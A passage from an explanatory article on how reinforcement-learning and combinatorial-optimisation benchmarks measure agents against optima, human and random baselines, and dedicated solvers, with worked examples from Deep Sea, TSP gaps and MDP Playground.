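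Ouerdane and colleagues built a family of two-dimensional tasks with a kink along a line and trained the same five algorithms for 30,000 steps, with five seeds each. SAC had the smallest average excess cost, at 1.05 times the optimum, followed by DDPG at 1.18. TD3 and PPO were both at about 5, and A2C was at 13. DDPG had ranked last on the vehicle in March. The researchers attribute the new ranking partly to the kink and partly to the short training budget, which favours algorithms that reuse experience.

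The gaps here are less exact than the March ones. The optimum is for continuous time, but the agents acted in steps of 0.05 seconds, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. One of the five configurations fails the optimality condition. The text excludes it but the caption of the results table includes it, so it is unclear whether the averages cover four tasks or five.

The October paper also describes a drone-like task in which the motors distort the agent's commands and the wind gusts don't follow a normal distribution. The optimum is still known because the designer constructs it for the undistorted commands, then translates it to account for the distortion. PPO and SAC came closest to the optimum, with excess costs of about 0.6 times the optimal cost, and DDPG did worst, at 2.2 times.

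Readers can use these numbers to check the verbal claims. Ouerdane and colleagues write that PPO is "near the certified optimum" on the vehicle. PPO was far closer than the other algorithms, but in the March results its excess cost was still about 16 times the optimal cost.

For partial observability, Ouerdane and colleagues offer theory and train no agents. They split an agent's distance from the full-state optimum into two parts:

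total gap = (agent's cost − best cost using only the observations) + (best cost using only the observations − best cost with the full state)

The first part is the agent's own shortfall. The second is the loss caused by missing information, which Tao and colleagues also allowed for in their Battleship ceiling. The construction makes the first part measurable by building the task around a summary of past observations known to contain everything relevant. As the paper points out, it can't do this for an arbitrary task with hidden states.

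A known optimum also lets researchers pool results from tasks with very different costs. Ouerdane and colleagues report an earlier experiment with 160 generated control problems, in which half of the PPO agents trained with the Adam optimiser and half with its variant RAdam. The variance of relative costs differed between the two groups by a factor of 2.6 (p ≈ 0.00002), so the choice of optimiser affected how consistent PPO was from task to task. Differences in scale between the tasks could have hidden this effect in the raw returns.

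### A random network as the optimal policy

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, took a more direct route to a known optimum. They generate a neural network with random weights and declare it the optimal policy. The states and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, the environment compares the agent's action with the network's action and computes

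reward = max(0, 1 − 4 × average difference)

If every number in the action is off by 0.1, the reward is 0.6. A perfect match earns 1, so the maximum return is the number of steps in the episode, which was 100 in the experiments.

The return of an agent that has learned nothing is less certain. Pleiss and colleagues write that an agent that always outputs 0.5 would get a return of 0, because its average difference from the optimal action is 0.25. But the formula sets negative rewards to zero at every step, so bad guesses don't cancel out good ones. If the optimal actions are spread evenly, as the design intends, this agent would average about 12 out of 100 in the default setting with four numbers per action, and an agent with a return of 15 would have learned almost nothing.

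The main advantage of these environments is that the designer can change one property at a time, such as the number of state variables or the delay before rewards arrive. In most suites, several such properties change together from one task to the next. Pleiss and colleagues trained PPO, TD3 and SAC with ten seeds per setting. PPO coped best with delayed rewards, and SAC with large state and action spaces. TD3 did very well on simple tasks but deteriorated fastest as the number of dimensions grew. They present these runs as a check that the environments work as intended, and explicitly not as new discoveries.

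Agents could also be tested on states outside the training range, since the network gives an optimal action for any input. Performance fell by an average of 1.4% just outside the range and 5.1% in the farthest region. Agents that did better inside the range tended to lose more outside it.

These tasks don't test planning, however, because the agent can earn the full reward from any state by matching the optimal action, and never has to accept a loss now for a gain later. In the converse-optimal tasks, an action affects future costs as well as the current one, so a short-sighted agent would do badly. A small gap in a Synthetic Monitoring Environment therefore shows that the agent can learn a complicated mapping from states to actions, but not that it can look ahead.

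### Human scores as a substitute for the ceiling

For most Atari games, nobody knows the best possible score. Researchers usually compare agents with a human player:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, DQN's published score was 401, compared with 1.7 for random play and 31.8 for the human player. DQN's normalised score is therefore (401 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,330%. The formula puts games with very different point ranges on one scale, but 100% is only the level of one professional games tester who had about two hours of practice on each game.

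Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde objected to this reference point in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). They proposed using human world records instead and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate. The Breakout record is 864, the maximum possible, because the game has only two walls of bricks. Replacing the tester's score with 864 lowers DQN's result from 1,330% to 46%.

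World records are also imperfect reference points. In games without a maximum score, a record may depend on how long someone was willing to play, so the comparison is fair only if the agent gets as much time. A record also depends on how many people have tried, so one in an obscure game may be easy to beat. Still, a record proves that a score is possible, so an agent below it has room to improve. An agent above the tester's score may have just as much room, but the normalised score doesn't show it. ARC-AGI-3 also scores agents against a human baseline, which raises the same question of which humans to use.

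### How far an agent can get without learning

The usual lower reference point is an agent that picks random actions. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, such an agent lasts about 22 steps out of 200, so a trained agent that lasts all 200 seems to have learned a lot.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, used a tougher baseline: small neural networks with random weights and no training. Unlike an agent that picks a new random action at every step, a random network follows a consistent rule, and some rules happen to work. On each of five standard control tasks, they drew 10,000 networks for each of three network sizes and ran each network for 20 episodes. They compared the scores with thresholds for solving each task, which they derived from public leaderboards.

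| Task | Best untrained network | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 195 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 96.1 | 90 |
| MountainCar | −120.2 | −110 |
| Acrobot | −72.8 | −60 |
| Pendulum | −635.3 | −140 |

In CartPole, more than 3% of the simplest networks passed the threshold. If a fraction *p* of networks solve a task, at least one of *N* random guesses will succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* = 0.03, a hundred guesses succeed 95% of the time, and the first success takes about 33 guesses on average. Oller and colleagues conclude that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. A learning algorithm that needs several hundred episodes to solve CartPole may be slower than guessing.

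The result for MountainCarContinuous, where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, is weaker because it comes from the best of 10,000 networks, and only the largest network size passed the threshold. Picking the best of so many favours networks that were lucky in their 20 episodes, so the winner might score lower in a fresh test. Luck is a less likely explanation in CartPole because hundreds of networks passed.

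Random guessing did not solve the other three tasks, and it fell far short on Pendulum, so a good score on those tasks is better evidence of learning. Random guessing works best with small networks, though, because the number of weights to guess grows quickly with network size. Oller and colleagues note that this makes the method hard to apply to tasks with visual input, such as Atari games. A task that random guessing can't solve may therefore just need a larger network, and could still be easy for a learning algorithm.

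## Combinatorial problems and dedicated solvers

Specialists in operations research have spent decades writing programs, called solvers, that find optimal or nearly optimal solutions to large instances of many routing, packing and scheduling problems. Researchers who train an agent on one of these problems therefore need to compare it with solvers, which are a much stronger baseline than random play, as well as with other agents.

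### The travelling salesman problem as an environment

In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), the agent picks one city after another and tries to make the round trip through all of them as short as possible. Jumanji's version places the cities at random in a unit square at each reset, so every episode is a new instance. The observation contains the cities' coordinates, the agent's current city, the route so far and an action mask. The return is the negative of the tour length.

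Suppose four cities lie along a straight road at kilometres −2, 0, 1 and 5, and the agent starts at 0. If it always goes to the nearest unvisited city, it drives to 1, −2 and 5 and then home, a total of 1 + 3 + 7 + 5 = 16 km. One of the shortest tours goes to 1, 5 and −2 and then home, for 1 + 4 + 7 + 2 = 14 km. Its second move is 1 km longer than in the first tour, but the trip home is 3 km shorter.

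The designer can subtract each distance as the agent travels it or subtract the tour's total length at the end. RL4CO, a library of such environments, subtracts the total at the end in its TSP with asymmetric distances. The choice matters if the algorithm discounts rewards. With a reward after every move, a discount factor below about 0.58 would make the 16 km tour score better, because its extra distance comes last. With a single final reward, discounting can't change the ranking, since all tours have the same number of moves.

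The TSP is fully observed and deterministic, so the agent could plan its whole tour before moving, just as a solver does. It can also construct many tours for the same instance and submit only the shortest. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) allows up to 128 candidate tours per instance in some tests. Papers should report the number of candidates, because the best of 128 tours is usually shorter than a single tour from the same policy.

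### The optimality gap

Researchers usually report tour lengths relative to the optimum:

optimality gap = 100% × (tour length − optimal length) / optimal length

In the four-city example, the greedy agent has a gap of (16 − 14) / 14, or 14.3%. For 100 cities scattered uniformly over the unit square, the optimal tour averages about 7.76 in length, a figure derived from the results in *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances* (2020). A policy whose tours average 8.00 therefore has a gap of about 3.1%. Visiting the cities in random order gives an average length of about 52.1 and a gap of 572%.

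Some papers use a different formula. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight combinatorial problems, uses a "primal gap", which divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and so can't exceed 100%. This reduces the random tour's gap from 572% to 85%. The two formulas give similar results for small gaps, but a primal gap of 50% means that the tour is twice as long as the best one. A solver that finds no valid solution gets 100%.

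For large instances, the optimum may be unknown, so researchers measure the gap against the best solution found so far. A gap of zero then means only that the solver matched the best known result.

### Solvers and learned policies

Concorde is an exact solver for the TSP, so it proves that its tour is the shortest. The proof can take a long time. According to Joshi and colleagues, the largest instance it had solved by 2020 had 109,399 cities and took 7.5 months. LKH-3 is a heuristic solver, which gives no proof. It starts with a complete tour and repeatedly replaces a few connections with shorter ones. OR-Tools is Google's free, general-purpose optimisation software.

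Feng and colleagues compared LKH-3 with three neural solvers, all in fast configurations, on standard test instances. LKH-3 ran on one processor core, while the neural solvers also used a graphics card. Each table cell gives the gap and the computing time.

| Cities | LKH-3 | SIL | DIFUSCO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 | 0.7%, 0.2 s | 0.8%, 27 s | 4.3%, 3 s | 17.0%, 6 s |
| 4,461 | 0.8%, 1 s | 2.6%, 39 s | 3.5%, 34 s | 16.0%, 81 s |
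| 18,512 | 1.2%, 5 s | 5.6%, 41 s | 30.7%, 266 s | 29.6%, 4,767 s |

LKH-3 was better and faster on all three. These times exclude training for the neural solvers. DIFUSCO and LEHD learn from solved examples, not rewards, so the table tests learned solvers in general rather than reinforcement learning.

MPGN, a reinforcement-learning method, did better on a scheduling problem in which jobs compete for machines. On the hard instances, it came within 1.5% of the best known schedules in about 69 seconds. CPLEX, a commercial solver, came within 0.01% but used the full hour.

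Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo (2021), in *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches*, point out that an exact solver may find a very good solution early and spend most of its time proving that it is optimal. The fair comparison is therefore between MPGN's schedule and the one CPLEX had found after 69 seconds, and the total running times alone don't show that MPGN is 50 times faster.

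### A hundred random cities

Papers on learned routing often test a new policy against older ones on 100 cities placed uniformly at random. Beating the older policies is weak evidence of progress, partly because they leave little room for improvement. *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model* already reported a gap of 0.037% from the optimum in 2020, using a neural network to guide a tree search. The instances are also easy for conventional solvers, which Feng and colleagues note can find the optimum for about 1,000 cities in seconds when distances are measured in straight lines.

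Accorsi and colleagues wrote their guidelines for vehicle routing, a relative of the TSP in which several vehicles with limited capacity deliver goods. They recommend testing on established public instances, because researchers who invent their own distribution for training and testing can unintentionally make the problem easier. They also recommend including the best available solver as a baseline. Many machine-learning researchers use OR-Tools because they mistakenly believe it is among the best. When solvers were given equal computing time on a standard set of instances, OR-Tools had an average gap of 4.01%, while the specialised solvers HGS-CVRP and SISR had average gaps of 0.11% and 0.19%. A policy with a gap of 2% would therefore beat OR-Tools comfortably but still be far behind the other two.

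Comparing computing times requires similar care, because solvers normally run on a single processor thread, while neural networks use graphics cards that do thousands of calculations at once. Accorsi and colleagues suggest also reporting the learned method's time on a single thread, or at least an estimate. They also suggest correcting times taken from older papers for differences in processor speed. In their example, the newer processor is 3.83 times as fast, so a minute on the old machine counts as about 16 seconds.

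They also recommend averaging over repeated runs and using a statistical test that compares two solvers instance by instance. Such a test can detect small differences. HGS-CVRP leads SISR by only 0.08 percentage points, but the p-value is about 0.000008. But SISR did better on the two largest instances that Accorsi and colleagues list, with 978 and 1,000 customers, so the overall winner may be the wrong choice for a large delivery company.

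The learned part may also contribute little to the result. Several TSP methods use a neural network to rate each possible connection between cities, then run a tree search guided by the ratings. In *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024), the search had an average gap of 0.79% on small public instances with a blank guide, and between 0.45% and 0.67% with four learned guides. In the 2020 paper, by contrast, the search without a guide had a gap of 498% on 100 cities. The search settings probably explain much of this difference, so a badly tuned search can make the network seem essential.

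Feng and colleagues removed the network from DIFUSCO to measure its contribution. On their easier TSP instances, the simple improvement procedure that remained had a gap of 20.1%, compared with 4.2% for the full method and 0.03% for the dedicated solver LKH-3. The network clearly improved the results, but the procedure it was added to was weak.

### What a small gap says about planning

The four-city example shows why a small gap can be evidence of planning. The best tour includes a longer move whose benefit appears only at the end. But simple rules also do fairly well on random cities. One rule, farthest insertion, starts with a small loop, repeatedly takes the city farthest from it, and inserts that city where it adds the least distance. *ASP* (2023) reports a gap of 7.5% for this rule on 100-city instances that aren't purely uniform, measured against the best method in the comparison.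 The rule never considers more than one insertion at a time, so a gap of 7% is little evidence that a learned policy can plan.

A gap of 0.1% is much harder to explain unless the network or the search around it accounts for the later effects of each choice. But this is evidence only about planning with complete information and exactly predictable results. An agent that must find a key while seeing only a small part of the grid faces a different problem, because it has to decide what to do before it knows where the key is.

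The network may also rely on regularities of the map. Feng and colleagues trained two networks on the Steiner tree problem, where the goal is to connect certain points in a graph using edges with the lowest total weight. Each network had to predict which extra points the best solution uses. The network trained on graphs whose edge weights were distances on a plane learned this quickly, while the one trained on graphs without such geometry made no progress. This suggests that the networks depend on local structure, although the second set of graphs was also built to be difficult.

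### One generator or four

To test how much the training distribution matters, Bonnet and colleagues trained two A2C agents on the TSP for 300 million steps each. One trained only on uniformly random cities, while the other also trained on instances from three custom generators, which cluster the cities, squeeze them towards a line, or push them away from a point.

Bonnet and colleagues took 102 public chip-design instances, each with between 131 and 744,710 points, and drew 50 points at random from each, ten times over, which gave 1,020 test instances. The agent with one generator produced tours with an average length of 6.090 (± 0.029), and the agent with four averaged 5.815 (± 0.025), about 4.5% shorter. On uniformly random cities, the two agents did about equally well, so testing only on those would not have shown the benefit of the extra generators.

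The result doesn't show how close to optimal either agent is, because Bonnet and colleagues give no optimal tour length for the chip instances. The gaps would be 6.8% and 2.0% if the optimum averaged 5.7, but 21.8% and 16.3% if it averaged 5.0. The optimum for uniform instances can't be used instead, since chip designs have a different layout. Concorde could have computed the optimal lengths, as it did for the generated instances in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (2022).

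The description is also inconsistent about the size of the training instances. According to the main text, both agents trained on 50 cities, but the appendix mentions 20. If 20 is correct, the experiment tested the agents on larger instances as well as on a new distribution. Fifty points out of several thousand preserve a chip's rough outline but not its fine detail, so the test does not closely resemble real chip design.

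### Larger instances

In another experiment, Bonnet and colleagues made three Jumanji environments harder and trained a new agent for each setting.

| Environment | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | 10-by-10 grid, 2 pairs | 98.3% of pairs connected |
| | 10-by-10 grid, 10 pairs | 88.5% |
| | 12-by-12 grid, 12 pairs | 85.5% |
| | 14-by-14 grid, 14 pairs | 78.5% |
| BinPack | 10 items | 99.3% of volume filled |
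| | 20 items | 93.4% |
| | 30 items | 87.0% |

A perfect agent would score 100% in every row, because every instance has a solution: the BinPack boxes come from a full container, and the Connector generator used here builds each pair by tracing a path. The decline is therefore a real loss of performance. But the training settings stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents needed more training or a better algorithm. In the 30-item setting, the agent could also see only 50 empty spaces when there could be up to 60, which may have reduced the volume it filled.

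As described earlier, the agent's success rate on the Rubik's cube fell more sharply as the number of scrambling turns increased. It also depended on cube size. The agent solved 82.9% of 4-by-4-by-4 cubes scrambled with three random turns but none scrambled with five, though it still solved most standard cubes after five turns.

Training a new agent for every problem size often takes too much computation, so researchers want policies that work on larger instances than they were trained on. Joshi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train identical networks on travelling salesman problems of different sizes, then tested them on 200 cities. The network trained on 20 to 50 cities did better than the one trained on 200, although training on 200 took 500 hours on university hardware and 12.8 million instances. Farthest insertion, a heuristic that needs no training, beat every network.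 The networks' poor results on 200 cities therefore came at least partly from the difficulty of learning large instances, and not only from the change of size.

*On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019) found a similar limit with networks trained on 20 to 100 cities. None came close to the optimum on the largest instances, which had up to 500 cities. Networks trained by reinforcement learning generalized better to different sizes than networks trained on solved examples.

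Testing a solver only at a familiar size can be misleading, as LEHD's results show. Its published gap is 0.72% on a standard set of random instances, but Feng and colleagues measured 10% on their easier TSP instances and 77% on the harder ones, which have between 10,000 and 10 million cities. Part of the 77% comes from counting the gap as 100% whenever LEHD found no tour within an hour. LEHD picks one city at a time, so the largest instance would need 10 million passes through the network.

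Factors other than size can also make instances difficult. Feng and colleagues also tested instances where the distance between two cities can depend on the direction of travel. The largest had only 932 cities, but a neural solver designed for such problems had an average gap of 15.5% on the hard set, compared with 0.08% for LKH-3.

Networks do better on large instances when they guide a classical search. In *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance* (2025), this approach had average gaps below 0.01% on five instances with 10,150 to 13,584 cities, given 1,800 seconds. The other solvers in the comparison all had average gaps within 0.17%, so most of the performance may come from the classical search.

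### The dispute over greedy algorithms

There was a similar dispute about baselines for the maximum independent set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two of them connected. In 2022, researchers at Amazon published a graph neural network for this and related problems and concluded that it matched or outperformed existing solvers. The method adjusts the network to minimise a loss function for the graph it is solving, and it isn't reinforcement learning because it has no agent or episodes.

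Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared the network with a simple greedy rule on random graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. The rule adds the node with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, deletes it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats. With five neighbours per node, the rule's sets were 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, the rule was more than 10,000 times as fast, although the network's times came from a published chart and a different computer. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argue that a new method should at least beat this rule before anyone takes it seriously.

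In their 2023 reply to the criticism, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber changed the type of network and one setting. On graphs with three neighbours per node, the new version reached about 94.7% of a theoretical upper limit, roughly matching the greedy rule, but with five neighbours it still did slightly worse. They also simplified a slow step that checks the solution for connected nodes, and reported that computing time now grows more slowly with graph size than the greedy rule's. They object that sparse random graphs favour greedy rules and differ from real networks, which often have a few highly connected hubs. On dense graphs for a different problem, their original network was typically within about 1% of the best results.

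The reply shows that the first network was far from the best of its kind. It doesn't support the original claim for this problem, because the greedy rule it matches is a weak baseline. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi cite standard methods that reach 98.4% and 98.7% of the same limit, where the true optimum is probably about 99.0%. Schuetz and colleagues also compare growth rates rather than total times, so it is unclear how much of the speed difference remains. Their point about unrepresentative graphs is fair, but it applies equally to their own original tests, which used the same kind of graph.

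In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) later tested newer methods on the same problem, including some based on reinforcement learning. They trained each learned method on 4,000 graphs and usually tested it on graphs from the same distribution, so a change of distribution can't explain most of the results. The table gives the average size of the set found on random graphs with an average of 100 neighbours per node. ReduMIS is a version of KaMIS, a leading solver for this problem.

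| Method | 1,000 nodes | 3,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ReduMIS | 66.6 | 201.5 |
| LwD (reinforcement learning) | 63.9 | 190.8 |
| LTFT (related to reinforcement learning) | 60.9 | 184.0 |
| Greedy rule | 60.6 | 183.6 |
| DIFUSCO | 55.4 | 171.4 |

LwD clearly beat the greedy rule, even though its training on the larger graphs stopped early. LTFT performed almost the same as the greedy rule because it had learned to behave much like it, which Wu and colleagues found by comparing the order in which the two methods pick nodes. On real social and collaboration networks, nearly all the methods, including the greedy rule, did about equally well. Those graphs were probably too easy to reveal differences between the methods, so using real data doesn't guarantee a useful test.

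### Language models that write the solver

*FrontierCO* also tests language models, which write programs to solve the problems rather than choosing cities or nodes themselves. In the simplest method, Self-Refine, OpenAI's o4-mini receives the best program so far and its results on a set of practice instances, then writes a new version. After 64 rounds, Feng and colleagues run the best program on the test instances for up to an hour per instance.

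In two cases, these programs had smaller average gaps than the specialised solver. On the hard vehicle-routing instances, a program produced by the FunSearch method had a gap of 6.52%, compared with 6.74% for HGS. On the easy independent-set instances, Self-Refine's program had a gap of 1.30%, compared with 1.51% for KaMIS. Neither lead is convincing, because the first is an average over ten instances whose gaps vary by several percentage points, and in the second KaMIS typically used about four minutes while the program used the full hour. Feng and colleagues don't report the instance-by-instance test that Accorsi and colleagues recommend.

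But the same methods did badly on the hard TSP instances, where their programs had gaps of 32% to 38%, compared with 2.9% for LKH-3. Here too, the models tuned their programs on much smaller instances than those in the test, which had up to 10 million cities instead of 1,000. Programs, like neural networks, can fail to scale, for example by running out of memory.

A good score in this test depends more on knowing and combining algorithms than on planning a route. Feng and colleagues found that the programs mostly reused well-known techniques, such as simulated annealing, and saw no really new algorithms. They tested a small model from early 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. They also suspect that each run may produce a different strategy, good or bad. One final program per problem can't show how much of a result was luck, so a fair test of a newer model would repeat the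 whole process several times.

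## Tasks built to isolate one ability

In most of the environments described so far, an agent can fail for several reasons. If it never opens the door in the key-and-door room, it may have explored badly, forgotten where it saw the key, or failed to connect the final reward with picking up the key. It scores 0 in each case. In a small environment, a designer can remove all but one of these difficulties, which is hardly possible in a commercial video game. This is probably the best argument for testing agents on small environments.

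### How bsuite isolates a difficulty

bsuite, with its separate experiment for each issue, takes this idea furthest. Osband and colleagues want each experiment to leave out anything that could confuse the result and to be hard enough that ordinary agents fail. It should also run in under 30 minutes on a standard processor and come in a graded series of difficulties.

The grading is especially informative in the one-bit memory experiment because it shows the episode length at which each agent starts to fail, which a single test at 100 steps would not. DQN, which has no memory, fails as soon as the episode is longer than one step. An A2C agent with a recurrent network does well up to 30 steps, but beyond that it is no better than chance. Osband and colleagues attribute this sharp cutoff to their training procedure, which passes error signals back through only 30 steps, so the network never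 learns to connect a reward with anything earlier.

The same result shows how hard it is to isolate an ability completely. The agent may have been able to store a bit for longer than 30 steps, but its training gave it no way to learn to do so. The limit was *credit assignment*, the process of working out which earlier events led to a reward.

bsuite also combines its experiments into seven scores, for basic learning, noise, reward scale, exploration, credit assignment, generalisation and memory. DQN did well on basic learning and very badly on exploration and memory. These combined scores are less specific than the individual experiments. CartPole, the pole-balancing task, counts towards basic learning, credit assignment and generalisation, so an agent that struggles with it for any reason loses points in all three.

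### Deep Sea

Deep Sea is bsuite's main test of exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an *N*-by-*N* grid and drops one row at every step, moving left or right. It loses 0.01/*N* for each move to the right and loses nothing for moves to the left. If it moves right at all *N* steps, it also gets a reward of 1, so the best possible return is 0.99. An agent that always moves left gets a return of 0.

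The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right is set at random for each square in advance. Otherwise, an agent could find the reward by chance by repeating one action.

A uniformly random policy moves right *N* times in a row with probability 2⁻ᴺ. At *N* = 20, it finds the reward on average once every 1,048,576 episodes. But only 210 squares are reachable, with two actions in each, so an agent that records which actions it has tried in each square, and tries a new one in every episode, will find the reward within 420 episodes.

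DQN is likely to do even worse than the random policy. In these experiments it picks a random action 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Once it has learned that moving right is penalized, it moves right only when it picks a random action, in about 2.5% of steps. Even at *N* = 10, it would then reach the reward about once in 10¹⁶ episodes.

An agent passes at size N if its average regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best return, drops below 0.9 in fewer than 2ᴺ episodes. The experiment stops after 10,000 episodes. An agent could pass by luck if it acted at random until its first success and then repeated the winning moves in every later episode. The table shows how likely this is.

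| Grid size *N* | Episodes a random policy needs on average | Chance of passing by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 42% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.9% |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 0.0008% |

Passing is therefore weak evidence of directed exploration at *N* = 10 and strong evidence at *N* = 20 or above. Like the key-and-door room, Deep Sea can be solved with a fixed list of actions, but the test is still valid because the score depends on how quickly the agent finds that list.

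Osband and colleagues tested agents on grids of sizes up to 50. DQN and A2C scored badly, but Bootstrapped DQN did well, and the number of episodes it needed grew slowly enough with grid size that the researchers expect it to handle larger grids too. Bootstrapped DQN trains several value networks and follows one of them for a whole episode. The networks give different value estimates for places the agent has rarely visited, so following some of them will take the agent there for many steps in a row.

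A further experiment by Osband and colleagues supports this explanation. They changed only the number of networks in the ensemble. Ensembles of fewer than ten could not solve large Deep Sea grids, while larger ones solved them reliably. Thirty networks did little better than ten.

### Pixels, noise and several goals

In Deep Sea, the agent observes a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the square it is in, so it never has to recognise the same place from different views. With camera images, an agent would have to judge whether a view is new or a familiar place seen from another angle, and success in Deep Sea is not evidence that it can do this.

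Deep Sea also has only one reward worth finding. In a world with many goals, an agent would have to decide when to stop searching and settle for what it has found. An agent that never stopped exploring would do badly in that world, but it could still find the reward in Deep Sea quickly.

bsuite partly covers these gaps. One version of Deep Sea adds random transitions and noisy rewards. Another exploration task asks the agent to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, where positions and speeds vary continuously. Even large ensembles failed some versions of that task. Osband and colleagues suspect unstable learning rather than poor exploration, which would mean that this task is less well isolated than Deep Sea.

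Osband led the development of Bootstrapped DQN and later bsuite, and both reflect the same view of what good exploration is. Castro warns that a new benchmark for one specific capability risks experimenter bias. The numbers in the table don't depend on anyone's views, so they still show that Bootstrapped DQN explores far better than chance, but they are weaker evidence that this kind of exploration is what agents lack in other environments.

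### Separate controls for delay, sparsity and noise

bsuite's experiments are separate tasks that differ in several ways at once. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, instead generate one simple environment and, as in the Synthetic Monitoring Environments described earlier, let the researcher change one property at a time.

The usual version has eight states, two of which end the episode, and eight actions. The agent gets a reward for passing through certain sequences of states. The main settings are:

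- the delay, *d*, between completing a sequence and getting the reward
- the length, *n*, of the sequences
- the density, which is the fraction of possible sequences that earn a reward
- the amount of noise in the transitions or the rewards

With six non-final states and *n* = 3, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences. A density of 0.25 means 30 of them earn a reward. A full DQN training run takes about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so testing five delays with ten training seeds each takes about half an hour.

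Delayed rewards and longer sequences both hurt every algorithm that Rajan and colleagues tested, and longer sequences hurt more, probably because they also require memory. A delayed reward is hard to learn from, but the best action still depends mainly on the current state, because rewards already earned will arrive anyway. Longer sequences also make learning harder, and to act well the agent has to remember how much of a sequence it has completed.

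When just 2% of transitions went to a random state, returns during training were clearly lower. The drop was much smaller when the trained agents were tested without noise, so the training curves made the learning look worse than it was. A3C, a relative of A2C, even did better after training with noisy transitions, probably because the noise made up for its poor exploration.

Simple environments are also good for finding bugs. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, failed on a toy task where DQN succeeded. Rajan and colleagues removed Rainbow's components one at a time and traced the failure to a bug in the software library's implementation of one of them. They then saw the same failure in larger environments.

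One study tested whether results from a toy environment apply elsewhere by adding delays and transition noise to four Atari games and varying the length and strength of actions in three simulated robots. For each experiment, it ranked the settings by the agent's performance and compared the ranking with the one from the toy environment. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 experiments. With five settings, unrelated rankings would agree that well about 12% of the time, or in about 3 of 24 experiments.

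However, such a correlation shows only that the same changes make both tasks harder. The algorithm that performs best with delays in the toy environment may not perform best with them in Atari. The one experiment with a correlation of 0 was DQN on Breakout with added delays. Breakout already has long delays between hitting the ball and scoring, so a few more steps may make little difference.

The results for action length were more useful. Performance peaked at an intermediate length in both the toy environment and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where choosing a better length sometimes doubled performance compared with the standard setting. The best length differed between the two, and Rajan and colleagues say that their toy environments can't be used to choose such values for larger ones.

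### Formulas for difficulty

In bsuite and MDP Playground, people decide what makes a task hard. Theorists have instead tried to calculate difficulty from the MDP itself. Most of this work concerns *tabular* agents, which keep a separate estimate for each action in each state and learn nothing about one state from another.

Conserva and Rauber's *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* divides difficulty into two kinds. *Visitation complexity* is the difficulty of reaching all the states. *Estimation complexity* is the difficulty of working out the best policy from the experience collected. Their 2022 software package, Colosseum, calculates measures of both.

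The *diameter* measures visitation complexity. For each pair of states, the designer finds the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter is the largest of these averages:

*D* = max over *s* ≠ *s*′ of [ min over π of (expected steps from *s* to *s*′ under π) ]

Ignoring the goal and the time limit, MiniGrid's 8-by-8 empty room has a diameter of 14, because an agent facing a wall in one corner needs ten steps and four turns to reach the opposite corner facing the same direction.

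The *suboptimality gap* of an action is the return an agent loses by taking it once and acting perfectly afterwards:

Δ(*s*, *a*) = *V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the best possible return from state *s*, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the best possible return after taking action *a* there. The agent needs a lot of experience to tell a suboptimal action from the best one when the gap Δ between them is small. Theorists therefore measure estimation complexity by summing 1/Δ over all suboptimal actions.

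Deep Sea shows the weaknesses of both measures. Diameter measures travel time for an agent that already knows the way. At *N* = 20, it is 38 steps, enough to finish one episode and cross the grid in the next. It grows in proportion to *N*, while the number of episodes a random policy needs to reach the reward doubles with each extra row.

The sum of 1/Δ is about 380,000, and almost all of it comes from squares where the choice of move hardly matters. On the 20 squares of the winning path, a wrong move lowers the return by nearly 1, so together they contribute about 20. On the other 190 squares, the agent has already missed the reward and moving right carries a penalty of only 0.0005, so each square contributes 2,000. Multiplying this penalty by ten would reduce the sum to about 38,000, but it would give the agent even more reason to avoid the winning path.

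Conserva and Rauber similarly point out that the diameter ignores rewards, and that a nearly optimal policy is easy to find in a task where every gap is tiny. In their experiments with empty MiniGrid rooms, the diameter and the gap-based measure rose roughly in line with the number of states, while the regret of a carefully tuned agent rose faster.

The Colosseum benchmark has 20 environments for each of four settings, chosen to vary in diameter and in how much the value of the next state depends on chance. The Colosseum paper also tested four neural-network agents from bsuite, giving each state a unique vector, such as its coordinates. The agents' regret was related to both measures, and the paper concluded that the measures apply beyond tabular agents.

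In the same experiment, Bootstrapped DQN, the best performer on Deep Sea, did worse than it had in bsuite. Although it needs few episodes to learn, it runs slowly and often ran out of its 40 minutes of computing time.

### The Pharos study

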